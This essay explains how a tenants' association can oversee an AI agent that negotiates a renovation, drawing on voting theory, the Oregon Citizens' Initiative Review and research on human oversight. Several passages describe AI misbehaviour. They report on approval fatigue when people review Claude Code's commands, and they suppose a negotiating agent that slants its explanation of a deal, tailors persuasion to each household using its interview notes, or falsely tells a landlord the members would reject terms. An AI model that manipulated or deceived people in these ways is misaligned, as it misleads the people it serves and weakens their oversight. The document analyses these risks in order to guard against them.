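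An association can use the finding on small adjustments to design its approval process, but an organiser could also misuse it. If people accept a proposal almost as readily when they can change 2 points as when they can change 10, an organiser could win support for a package by letting tenants choose the colour of the front doors. The tenants' satisfaction would then be very weak evidence that they had any say over the rent.

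### From individual trades to a joint decision

The chip game leaves out the hardest part of the tenants' problem, which is that a renovation package applies to every household, including those that would have declined it. In the game, each player decided only for herself. A player who disliked an offer could decline it and keep her chips, and the third player could still accept, because a trade needed only one player besides the proposer to agree.

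Giving each household the same right to refuse would make agreement very unlikely. If each of the 100 households has a 99 percent chance of accepting, and they decide independently, the chance that all accept is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. At 97 percent each, it falls to about 5 percent. One household could also withhold its consent until it received a private favour.

Ana can shrink her own offer without changing anyone else's, but the landlord can sign only one package, so somebody has to merge the households' edits. A night-shift worker may move the drilling to the afternoon, which makes the works last longer. A neighbour with a newborn may have accepted the draft only because it promised a quick finish. Since the draft has changed, the agent should treat the neighbour's acceptance as expired and ask again.

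The association can avoid much of this by separating personal terms from shared ones. Each household could choose its own two weeks for indoor works from a six-week period, or decide whether to stay home or move out while the builders are there. If the landlord has agreed to those options in advance, a household can change its choice without reopening the talks, as long as the builders have room in the schedule. The rent rise, the list of works and the overall timetable affect everybody, so an edit to one of those should go to the committee as a request, with the household's reason.

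The households could also let an agent handle the personal terms within limits they set themselves. Zhu and colleagues outline this arrangement for their game. A player sets a minimum gain, a maximum trade size and colours the Delegate may never give away, and has a few seconds to veto each trade before it goes through. Ordinary code checks each offer against these limits, as it would check the tenants' rent cap. A household might forbid any works during school exams and let the agent arrange the rest with the builders. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the arrangement on people, and it would not help with the rent, because a limit set by one household may lead another to vote no.

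## Review before the vote: who checks the terms and what they see

Each household can choose its own two weeks of building work, but the rent rise is the same for everyone. Most of the 100 households will never read the whole contract. With a review gate, the package can't go to a vote until a few people with time to read the contract in full have done so.

### Who reviews, and with what powers

A surveyor can tell whether the price of the new windows is reasonable, and a lawyer can spot a clause that gives up a right to repairs, but neither knows the tenants' circumstances, such as who works nights. The association can therefore add a few tenants to the review panel, chosen by lot because volunteers tend to be the people with the strongest views. Committee members who approved the agent's offers and the company that supplies the agent should stay off the panel, since they would be checking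 their own work.

The panel needs rules about what it can do with a bad package. It could return the package with reasons, so that the agent reopens talks on the terms in question. It could attach a warning that every household sees with its ballot. Or it could block the vote.

Blocking lets five people stop 100 households from voting on a deal that most of them may want. It makes sense to reserve it for defects that a majority vote can't fix, such as an unlawful term, the lack of a tenant's consent where the rules require it, or a text that differs from the one the landlord agreed to. A warning is enough for a rent rise that merely looks high.

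Returning a package is also risky, because the landlord can ask for changes once the talks reopen, so the panel should collect all its objections and send them back together. It also needs a deadline, say ten days, or a reviewer who dislikes the deal could block it by waiting for the landlord's offer to lapse. Members may still be able to object during a veto window after the vote, but the panel can get a term changed before anyone has voted for it.

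### What the reviewers receive

The reviewers need the full text, including the annexes, and a marked-up comparison with the last draft the households saw. Suppose that draft promised "no more than 15 days of work in any home" and the final version says "15 days, excluding preparation". Reviewers who see only the final text may not notice a problem, but the comparison would show them that "excluding preparation" was added, which may leave the total time in each home without a limit.

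Reviewers also need the record of offers that either side rejected. If the landlord offered a 2.5 percent rent rise without the new heating and the agent turned it down, the reviewers can ask whether the households would have done the same. Because this record shows how much the association was willing to concede, reviewers must keep it private even after a "no" vote, when the agent would return to the same landlord.

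Average effects can hide the worst ones. A 4 percent rise on a rent of €1,000 costs every household €40 a month. A household with a monthly income of €3,000 has €2,000 left after rent, so it loses 2 percent of that. A household with €1,400 has €400 left and loses 10 percent. The panel should see a short list of the households that lose most, in money and in disruption, without their names where possible.

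All of this should come straight from the message log and the contract files. If the agent writes its own account of the talks, the reviewers check only what it included.

### Five readers and one summary

Several reviewers can catch much more than one. Suppose the package contains a harmful clause and each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing it. Each then has a 70 percent chance of missing it, and if five reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

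1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

or 83 percent. But if all five read the same AI summary, and the summary omits the clause, the chance is zero. A sixth or a sixtieth reader of that summary would not help.

The panel recovers much of the loss if even a few members read the original contract. If one of the five reads it, the panel has a 30 percent chance of catching the omitted clause. That chance rises to 51 percent with two readers and 66 percent with three.

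Independence can also fail when reviewers skim because they expect the others to read carefully. If skimming cuts each reviewer's chance of catching the clause to 10 percent, five of them together catch it only 41 percent of the time, while two careful readers with a 60 percent chance each would catch it 84 percent of the time. Some clauses are also hard to spot, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

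The association can keep reviewers' judgments independent by having them each read the contract and write down their concerns alone before they open any summary or talk to each other. It can also make one person responsible for each part of the text, so that nobody assumes someone else has read the annex on temporary housing.

### When approval becomes a habit

The 30 percent in that example may be generous. Some of the best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. It originally asked the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users approved 97 percent of the requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

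A high approval rate proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to use the tool and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If five reviewers each independently caught 13.6 percent of harmful clauses, together they would catch 52 percent, or 23 percent if each caught 5 percent.

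Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to protect. Tenants reading a contract that sets their rent should do better, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

The study also shows that the testers did worse on the dangerous commands that an automatic checking program missed. The program missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the program's. Adding the human check to the automatic one would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

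Users rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but plans come up less often than permission requests and give the reader something to disagree with. This is a reason to have the committee review the whole package once, thoroughly, rather than approve every message the agent sends.

An association could also adapt the planted-command test by giving the panel a practice contract with a few harmful clauses and counting how many each reviewer finds. That would replace the guess of 30 percent with a measurement, and the practice might make people read the real package more closely.

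### Automation bias

Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output as a substitute for checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, those students were more likely to miss it than students who had only the gauges.

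Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation did not flag. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not these errors of omission. A panel that relies on an AI summary is at risk of the same kind of error when the summary leaves out a clause.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight required. He argues that such policies can also do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use and by shifting the blame for its errors from the agency that bought it to the official who failed to catch them. Green would require the agency to justify using the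 algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before using the algorithm.

For the tenants, the equivalent would be to test the review procedure and show members the results before the agent gets its mandate. Green's point about blame also applies. If the panel misses a harmful clause, the committee and the agent's supplier can both say that the reviewers approved it. The association's rules should state that a review does not relieve either of them of responsibility.

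### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

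Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters here for the same reason it does on a tenants' panel.

The duties cover AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the courts. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. An amending law has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

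An agent that bargains over a renovation for tenants probably falls outside the list. The list includes systems meant to influence how people vote in elections or referendums, but that presumably means public votes. An employer's system that decides on terms of work would come closer to being covered. Even where Article 14 applies, it has a gap. Skitka and colleagues found that awareness of automation bias did not stop people from missing what the machine left out.

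### Should software do the checking?

In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue against letting another program review the deal, even if a program catches most of the dangerous commands that people approve out of habit. They think that each new layer of automated control leaves less room for human decisions, and that people must lead the auditing of AI agents. Their argument is about democracy, and they don't test whether human auditors catch more.

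The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Almost everyone agrees that a command which wipes a company's database is dangerous, so a program can learn to recognise it. But whether afternoon drilling is worse than morning drilling depends on who lives in the building. A program can compare every figure in the contract with the mandate, as reliably on page 40 as on page 1. People should decide whether a term is fair to those it affects. Reviewers should write down their own concerns before they see the program's list of mismatches, so that they don't treat everything missing from the list as safe.

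### The better deal nobody sees

A reviewer who reads the contract can find a harmful clause but can't tell whether the agent missed a better deal. Suppose the agent returns with a rent increase of 3.9 percent when a better negotiator would have got 3.3. The result looks like a success because it is within the 4 percent cap. On monthly rents of €1,000, the difference costs each household €72 a year and the whole building €7,200.

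Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice this kind of loss. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them in an office marketplace. Each agent had a budget of $100 and instructions from a short interview with the employee it represented. Once trading began, the agents made deals without asking anyone. In the run that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

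Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, and nobody knew about the difference. For the same item, a seller with the stronger agent received $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with the stronger agent paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the weaker agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while the stronger one got $65 for it from the same buyer.

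The employees did not appear to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the stronger agent's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker agent's 4.06. Averages on such a scale can mislead, because a deal unfair to the buyer may cancel out one unfair to the seller. But satisfaction with individual deals did not clearly differ either.

Anthropic also asked people to rank the runs by everything they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had the weaker agent in one mixed run and the stronger agent in the other, 17 preferred the stronger agent's result and 11 preferred the weaker agent's. Chance could easily produce that split, but a test with only 28 people would have detected only a large difference, so the result doesn't show that people couldn't tell the agents' results apart. The employees could also compare the results of all four runs side by side, while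 a tenant will see only one package.

Telling the agent to be tougher may not help. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell more items or pay less. They sold at higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

The panel therefore needs comparisons from outside the talks to judge a bargain. A surveyor can estimate what the works should cost before seeing the landlord's figure. Other tenants' associations may share what they paid for similar renovations. The association could also imitate Anthropic's repeated runs by having several agents bargain with a simulated landlord under the same mandate. If most of them get about 3.3 percent and the real agent got 3.9, the reviewers have a reason to read the record of rejected offers closely, but not proof of a bad deal, since the simulated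 landlord's limits are guesses.

### Who explains the deal

The agent that negotiated the package is a poor choice to explain it to the reviewers and members, even though it has the most information about the terms. If its instructions are to get a deal ratified, its explanation is likely to favour the deal. It also has the notes from its interviews with the households, so it could give each household the argument most likely to persuade it.

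Current AI systems would be good at this kind of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, been paid to research them and could earn bonuses, moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

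The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across all types of persuader, those who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

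Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up. Their sense of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. A household that feels well informed after a long chat with the agent may therefore be badly informed.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That doesn't help the tenants much, because they vote while the persuasion is fresh, and the vote fixes a rent rise for years. A delay between the explanation and the vote might help, but the study did not measure opinions after days or weeks, so its results can't show how long the delay should be.

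The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with strangers, and people may be harder to persuade about their own rent. The researchers also tested persuasion with real money, in a study where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence, but this is still little evidence about a contract that costs €480 a year.

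The association should have someone else explain the deal, either a person or a separate AI system with no access to the household interviews and no instruction to win the vote. The explanation should include the case against the deal and give the clause number for each claim so that readers can check it. A strict word limit would remove much of the advantage that comes from volume. Telling people that an AI wrote the text is probably not enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

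### The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregon has tried a short, balanced explanation by people with no stake in the outcome. Its citizens can propose laws by petition, and voters then decide on them at a general election. In 2009 the state legislature created the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small random panel studies one of these proposals and writes a page about it for everyone else. The legislature made it permanent in 2011. The rules are in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum*:

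1. A commission chooses a measure and selects 18 to 24 voters at random. As far as possible, the panel matches the electorate in where people live, their party, how often they vote and their age. The commission pays the panelists for their time.
2. The panel meets for three to five days in a row, for at least 24 hours in total, with two trained moderators.
3. Two supporters and two opponents of the measure present their cases. They get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise.
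4. The panel can write its key findings, a statement for the measure and a statement against it, each of up to 250 words. If the panel is unanimous, a notice that no panelist took the opposing position can replace the missing statement.
5. Supporters and opponents can comment on the drafts, and the panel decides whether to change anything.
6. The state prints the statements in the official pamphlet for voters, with a notice that they are not the state's own opinion.

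The panel has no power to block a measure or send it back. It can only annotate.

*Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) evaluated the nine reviews held between 2010 and 2014, including trial runs in Colorado and Phoenix. The 2014 panels met for four days, spending the first on orientation, the next two on questions and hearings, and the last on writing. Most of the claims in the panels' statements were accurate, and a few statements contained one minor error.

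To see whether the statements helped voters, Gastil and colleagues gave people factual questions about the measures. The table shows the share of correct answers in 2014:

| Measure | Did not read the statement | Read the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, open primaries | 36% | 44% |
| Oregon, labels on genetically modified food | 39% | 56% |
| Jackson County, ban on genetically modified crops | 50% | 65% |
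| Colorado, labels on genetically modified food | 36% | 50% |
| Phoenix, pension reform | 34% | 44% |

Across all five, after adjustment for age, education and other traits, readers answered 12.9 percentage points more of the questions correctly. The gap between voters with a college degree and those with at most a high-school education was 8.8 points.

The true effect is probably smaller. The researchers counted people as readers only if they spent at least 30 seconds on the page. In the Oregon survey, 630 people were assigned a statement but only 309 appear in the comparison, while all 324 people in the control group do. Those who stayed on the page may already have been more attentive. In Phoenix, people chose whether to read the statement, so that row does not come from a randomised comparison. Still, the gain appeared on every measure, and people would be expected to learn something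 from reading a page of facts.

### Knowledge, votes and the order of arguments

Some statements also changed how people meant to vote. In Oregon, 44 percent of those who had seen the panel's statement supported open primaries, compared with 56 percent of the control group. In Jackson County, 75 percent of readers supported the crop ban, compared with 63 percent of the control group. Support for food labels in Oregon did not differ between the groups. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* found that a statement from the first year changed how readers weighed competing values, but the 2014 surveys in Jackson County and Colorado found no such change.

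Readers seem to have used a panel's findings more than its endorsement. Oregon's statements report how many panelists favoured the measure, but removing that tally made no significant difference to how readers voted. In 2010 a panel backed medical marijuana by 13 votes to 11, yet people who read its statement became more likely to oppose the measure, perhaps because the first finding listed was a doubt about enforcement. That same year, voters passed a sentencing law that a panel had rejected by 21 to 3. In *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, Gastil (2014) describes a panel's findings as a better shortcut for busy voters than a party's endorsement, because the findings come from people like them who have studied the question.

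The order of arguments can influence how readers judge them, even when the text is fair. When the arguments for the Jackson County measure came first, 63 percent of readers rated the arguments against it as weak or very weak. When the arguments against it came first, 61 percent rated them as strong or very strong. The order did not significantly change how people voted, but a tenants' association could avoid favoring either side by printing half of its leaflets in each order.

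The panels worked less well when the organisers rushed them or gave them ready-made text. In 2014 the organisers cut the reviews from five days to four, mostly dropped neutral experts, and had panelists start from a list of claims written largely by the two campaigns. The panel on food labels in Oregon often did not understand its tasks and ran short of time, and its members complained that they could not edit parts of their statement after drafting them. Gastil and colleagues recommend bringing back neutral witnesses, protecting the time for writing, and letting panelists develop their own claims and edit the campaigns' claims before ranking them. A tenants' panel that starts from the agent's summary would repeat the Oregon mistake of starting from ready-made text.

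Funding is another weak point. By law, the commission must cancel an election's reviews if it cannot pay for them four months beforehand. It may not take money from companies, unions or political committees, and an early briefing by the Oregon Legislature says it relied on gifts and grants and had no permanent staff. When Gastil and colleagues asked voters what they most needed to know to trust a statement, the top answer was who had paid for the review. If the landlord offers to pay the surveyor's fee, the tenants should at least know this before they vote.

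The association could not ask 20 tenants to give up four days, but it might get five to give up two evenings, with the surveyor and the lawyer as neutral witnesses and one person to argue each side. Nobody has tested a version that small, and five people can't represent 100 households as well as 20 can. The association can print the panel's page on the back of the ballot paper, so reaching voters should be easier than in Oregon, where only 36 percent of voters read the statements in 2014.

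## Voting on the package: thresholds, quorums and amendments

Once the package is on the ballot, the 100 households can reject it but not change it, so whoever wrote it has already made much of the decision. A majority can even approve a package with terms that almost every household would prefer to change.

### The power of the only proposal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how far this power extends. They considered American localities where officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. If residents reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law, which can be zero. Romer and Rosenthal call the officials the agenda setter and assume that they want to spend as much as possible. When anyone can put forward a rival proposal, competition should push spending towards the amount preferred by the median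 voter (the one in the middle when voters are ranked by preferred amount). Without rivals, the setter can ask for more, up to the point where half the voters would rather have the fallback.

The same reasoning applies to the tenants if the landlord wants the largest possible programme, perhaps because it raises the value of the building, and the agent brings back whatever the landlord will sign. Let p be a household's preferred rise, x the rise in the package, and q the rise that applies if the package fails. Under the acceptance rule that Briman and colleagues use, each household votes for whichever of x and q is closer to p. When x is higher than q, it votes yes if p lies above the halfway point:

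p > (x + q)/2

If rejection means no rise, q is 0, and a household votes yes when its preferred rise is more than half the proposed one. Since preferred rises run evenly from 0 to 10 percent, the share of households voting yes is

1 − x/20

A rent rise of 4 percent gets 80 percent of the votes, and a rise of 6 percent gets 70. At 10 percent the vote is tied, so a landlord who needs a simple majority can get a rise of almost 10 percent, twice what the median household wants. All but the keenest households would prefer a slightly smaller rise, yet half of them vote yes. On average, a 10 percent rise is 5 percentage points away from a household's preferred figure, the same as with no renovation, while a 5 percent rise is 2.5 points away.

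Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows the voters' preferences. A school superintendent can only guess at them, so he or she has to leave a margin for error. An AI agent that has interviewed every household comes much closer to knowing them, so it could aim for 9.5 percent and a narrow win. The mandate's 4 percent cap prevents this as long as it holds. If the committee keeps raising it to get a deal, the committee becomes the agenda setter.

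Voters may also be unsure what the setter wants. Lupia (1992) models voters who know the status quo better than the proposal and don't know its author's aims, but can use credible endorsements as a guide. The review panel's page on the back of the ballot could serve as such an endorsement for the tenants.

### Why a bad fallback helps the landlord

The size of the package that can pass depends heavily on what happens if it fails. Suppose that if the members vote no, the tenancy agreements still allow the landlord a 2 percent rise for basic repairs. With q at 2, the yes share is 1 − (x + 2)/20, and the largest rise that a simple majority will pass drops from 10 percent to 8. Ninety of the 100 households prefer 8 to 10, so most are better off because the landlord can charge 2 percent without asking. Romer and Rosenthal found the same effect with taxes and called it "seemingly perverse". If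 the fallback were 5 percent or more, no higher rise could pass.

A worse fallback has the opposite effect. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and residents will approve a more expensive new one if the old one is in worse condition. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition, provided it was worth building. The tenants' equivalent of the old bridge might be a leaking roof. Suppose another year of leaks bothers every household as much as moving 2 points further from its preferred rise. Then a rise of up to 12 percent can pass, which is more than any household wants.

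A landlord who puts off repairs before the talks can therefore get more out of the vote. The association should get urgent repairs done, or at least promised in writing, before it votes on anything else.

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their theory on Oregon's school districts, where the amount a district could levy without a vote depended on its spending in 1916. That spending has little to do with what later voters wanted. Their theory predicts that districts with a low 1916 base would spend more. They were still developing the test when they published their 1978 paper, so it includes no result.

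### Raising the threshold

A stricter threshold limits what the landlord can get. If a package needs a share t of the votes, the largest rise that can pass is

20 × (1 − t) − q

provided this is higher than q.

| Votes needed | Largest rise if rejection means no rise | Largest rise if rejection means 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 8% |
| 60 percent | 8% | 6% |
| Two-thirds | 6.7% | 4.7% |
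| 70 percent, as in the Dutch rule | 6% | 4% |
| Three-quarters | 5% | 3% |
| 90 percent | 2% | None above 2% |

With no rise as the fallback, a three-quarters threshold happens, with these numbers, to produce exactly the median household's preference. With a 2 percent fallback, the same threshold allows a rise of at most 3 percent, which is less than the median household wants. At a 90 percent threshold, 11 households can block a 5 percent rise that 75 households would vote for. A high threshold prevents a landlord from going far above the median preference, but it doesn't raise the package to that level if the landlord or the committee proposes too little.

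### Letting members amend the package

Amendments bring the package to the middle, at least when the rent is the only issue. Suppose the package proposes 8 percent and somebody moves to replace this with 5. The change passes with the votes of the 65 households that prefer less than 6.5 percent. No further amendment can then pass. A motion for 6 percent wins only the 45 households that prefer more than 5.5, and a motion for 4 wins only the 45 that prefer less than 4.5. In the final vote, 5 percent beats no renovation by 75 to 25.

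When a package has several parts, the order of the votes can decide the outcome. In the earlier Schulze example, the tenants ranked windows, heating and the roof, and every option lost to one of the others. A chair who wants the roof done first can start with a vote between windows and heating. Windows wins that vote, then loses to the roof by 60 to 40. The chair could make either of the other options win by starting with a different pair. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone.

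Members can protect themselves by thinking ahead. The 40 households that ranked windows first and heating second can see that windows will lose to the roof in the second vote. If they vote for heating in the first, heating wins and then beats the roof by 75 to 25, so they get their second choice instead of their last. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* summarises theories in which such strategic voting greatly reduces the chair's power. It also shows that the chair regains some influence under the wider range of procedures that real legislatures allow. Most tenants will not plan two votes ahead, so the association should use a ranked voting method, such as the Schulze method, when it chooses among several options.

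The bigger difficulty is that any amendment needs the landlord's agreement. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988), a study of how governments bargain abroad while keeping support at home, identifies this as the one formal constraint on ratification. Both sides must approve the identical text, so an amendment counts as a rejection unless the other side agrees to it. If the landlord will not renovate for less than 6 percent, amending the package to 5 percent ends a deal that 70 households preferred to no deal. Romer and Rosenthal also give a reason to accept some agenda control. When there is a status quo to fall back on, open competition among proposals can cycle without reaching a decision, whereas a single proposal always produces one.

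Members therefore need to make their changes before the agent and the landlord settle the final text. American trade policy took a similar approach after Congress failed to ratify part of an international trade deal in the 1960s. According to Putnam, a 1974 law guaranteed other countries a yes-or-no vote in Congress on future deals. In return, it set up committees through which American industries could talk to the negotiators during the bargaining.

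The tenants could also ask the landlord to sign more than one package. If the landlord is willing to do a small programme for 5 percent, a medium one for 7 and a full one for 10, the members can choose among them without reopening the talks. The 5 percent programme would win. The landlord can limit the members' choice by offering only packages at 9 and 10 percent, so the agent should bargain as hard over which options go on the ballot as over the terms of each.

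### Two-level games

So far, the landlord has asked for as much as the members would pass. In practice, the agent can use the members' vote as a reason to refuse. Putnam calls this a two-level game, in which negotiators look for a deal with each other at one level and each side's own people decide whether to ratify it at the other. A side's "win-set" is the set of deals its people would ratify. If rejecting a deal means no rent rise, the tenants' win-set includes rises of up to 10 percent under a simple majority and up to 5 percent under a three-quarters rule.

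A small win-set can be an advantage. American presidents need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. The tenants' agent could likewise tell the landlord that 7 percent would fail under the association's two-thirds rule. But if the win-set is too small to overlap with what the landlord would accept, no deal is possible.

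The size of this trade-off depends on the lowest rise the landlord would accept. Suppose the tenants think this figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, and that the two sides split the difference between it and the highest rise that can pass. The last column shows how far the result is, on average, from the 5 percent that the median household wants, counting a failed deal as 5 points away:

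| Votes needed | Chance of a deal | Average rise if there is a deal | Median household's average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |
| 60 percent | 80% | 6% | 2.0 points |
| Two-thirds | 67% | 5% | 2.2 points |
| Three-quarters | 50% | 3.75% | 3.1 points |

In this example, the median household does best with a threshold of around 60 percent. A stricter threshold leads to a lower rent rise when a deal passes, but too many deals fail. A stricter threshold would look better if the tenants had good reason to think the landlord would accept a very small rise, and a looser one would look better if the building badly needed the work.

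The landlord also has to believe that the threshold is real. An AI agent can easily write "our members would never accept that" even when it is untrue, and landlords will learn to ignore it. But a landlord can check a two-thirds rule in the association's constitution, provided the association adopted it before the talks began. The association should therefore disclose the threshold but keep the interviews secret, because a landlord who knew both could calculate the highest rent rise that would pass.

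A narrow win-set also creates the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, where a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and the members vote it down. The other side may not be able to tell this from a trick. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the other governments worried about whether President Carter could deliver what he promised on energy, and the Americans worked hard to convince them that he could. A landlord who has seen one package fail may demand proof of support before discussing another. The agent could offer a preliminary vote among the members on the main terms, but this would show the landlord how strong that support is.

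A divided membership can make a deal easier to reach. Suppose the agent could bring back a package built around either windows or heating. Forty-five households would accept only windows, 45 would accept only heating, and 10 prefer heating but would take either. Each package would then pass by 55 to 45. Putnam uses the same numbers to show that internally divided countries can find it easier to strike a deal. The landlord also gains some of the agenda setter's power, because it can pick whichever acceptable package suits it best. Heating would win a direct vote between the two, but if the landlord prefers windows and offers nothing else, the members will ratify windows.

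### What happens after a no vote

Romer and Rosenthal studied a single vote, but union members voting on a tentative contract know that a rejected offer may not be the last one. US federal labour law leaves ratification to each union's own rules, and members vote to send negotiators back to bargain.

In September 2024, Boeing's roughly 33,000 machinists in the Pacific Northwest rejected a deal that their union leaders had recommended, with almost 95 percent voting against it. The deal would have raised pay by 25 percent over four years. The machinists went on strike, and in October 64 percent voted against a 35 percent raise. In November, 59 percent voted to accept 38 percent. They got better terms but lost more than seven weeks of wages during the strike.

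Their union's rules also show why the exact effect of a "no" vote matters. A simple majority could reject the contract, but a strike needed two-thirds. If most members had voted no but fewer than two-thirds had voted to strike, the rejected offer would have taken effect anyway.

The chance of a second offer affects which tenants should vote yes. If the landlord proposes 10 percent and households expect 7 percent next time, only the 15 households that prefer more than 8.5 percent should vote yes. But the tenants have less leverage than machinists who can stop production, and a landlord can leave the building as it is. If they vote no expecting a better offer and none comes, they are left with the leaking roof. The agent should therefore tell members before the vote whether the landlord has agreed to keep talking, and it should not call an offer final unless the landlord has said so in writing.

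Households that vote no can also tick their main reason on the ballot (the rent, the dates or the works inside the home), so the agent knows what to ask the landlord for. Without those reasons, the agent can't tell from a vote of 45 to 55 whether taking one percentage point off the rent rise would have been enough to pass the package.

### Separate majorities for those most affected

A single count of all votes can hide a group that bears most of the cost. Suppose the 40 households that prefer a rise below 4 percent are also the poorest. Under a simple majority, the rest of the building can impose a rise of almost 10 percent on them. If the rules also require a majority among those 40, no rise above 4 percent can pass, which is a lower limit than a three-quarters threshold for the whole building would set.

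This protection would also let 20 of those households block a package that the other 80 all supported. If only the six households that lose their kitchens get a separate vote, just three of them can stop the package, and the landlord may be tempted to win over one or two with a private favour. The association can limit this by giving the six a vote only on the kitchen works and the related compensation. It should also define the groups before anyone knows the terms, so that nobody can choose the groups to produce a particular result.

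For decades, US bankruptcy law has used group votes under Chapter 11, which lets a company reorganise its debts while it stays in business. A Chapter 11 plan sorts the creditors into classes. A class accepts the plan if the creditors who vote yes hold at least two-thirds of the money owed to those voting and make up more than half of them by number. Suppose a class consists of a bank owed $600,000 and nine suppliers owed $400,000 between them, and all ten vote. Neither the bank nor the suppliers can pass the plan alone, because the bank has only one vote out of ten and the suppliers are owed only 40 percent of the money.

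A judge may approve the plan even if a class votes against it, as long as at least one other class that the plan leaves worse off has accepted it and the plan treats the objecting class fairly. Every creditor who voted no must also get at least as much as they would in a liquidation. A tenants' association could copy this last rule with a guarantee that no vote can take away, such as a cap on the share of income any household has to pay in rent.

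Bankruptcy law also limits the agenda setter. For the first 120 days, only the company can propose a plan. A court can extend this period to at most 18 months. Once it ends, creditors can propose their own plans. Under a similar rule for the tenants, any 20 households could instruct the agent to seek different terms if it had brought back no package within a set time or the members had rejected one.

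British Columbia combined a high threshold with a regional one in its 2005 referendum on a new voting system, which a citizens' assembly had recommended almost unanimously. To pass, the proposal needed 60 percent of the vote province-wide and a majority in at least 60 percent of the electoral districts. It won a majority in 77 of 79 districts but only 57.7 percent of the vote, so it failed. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39 percent supported it.

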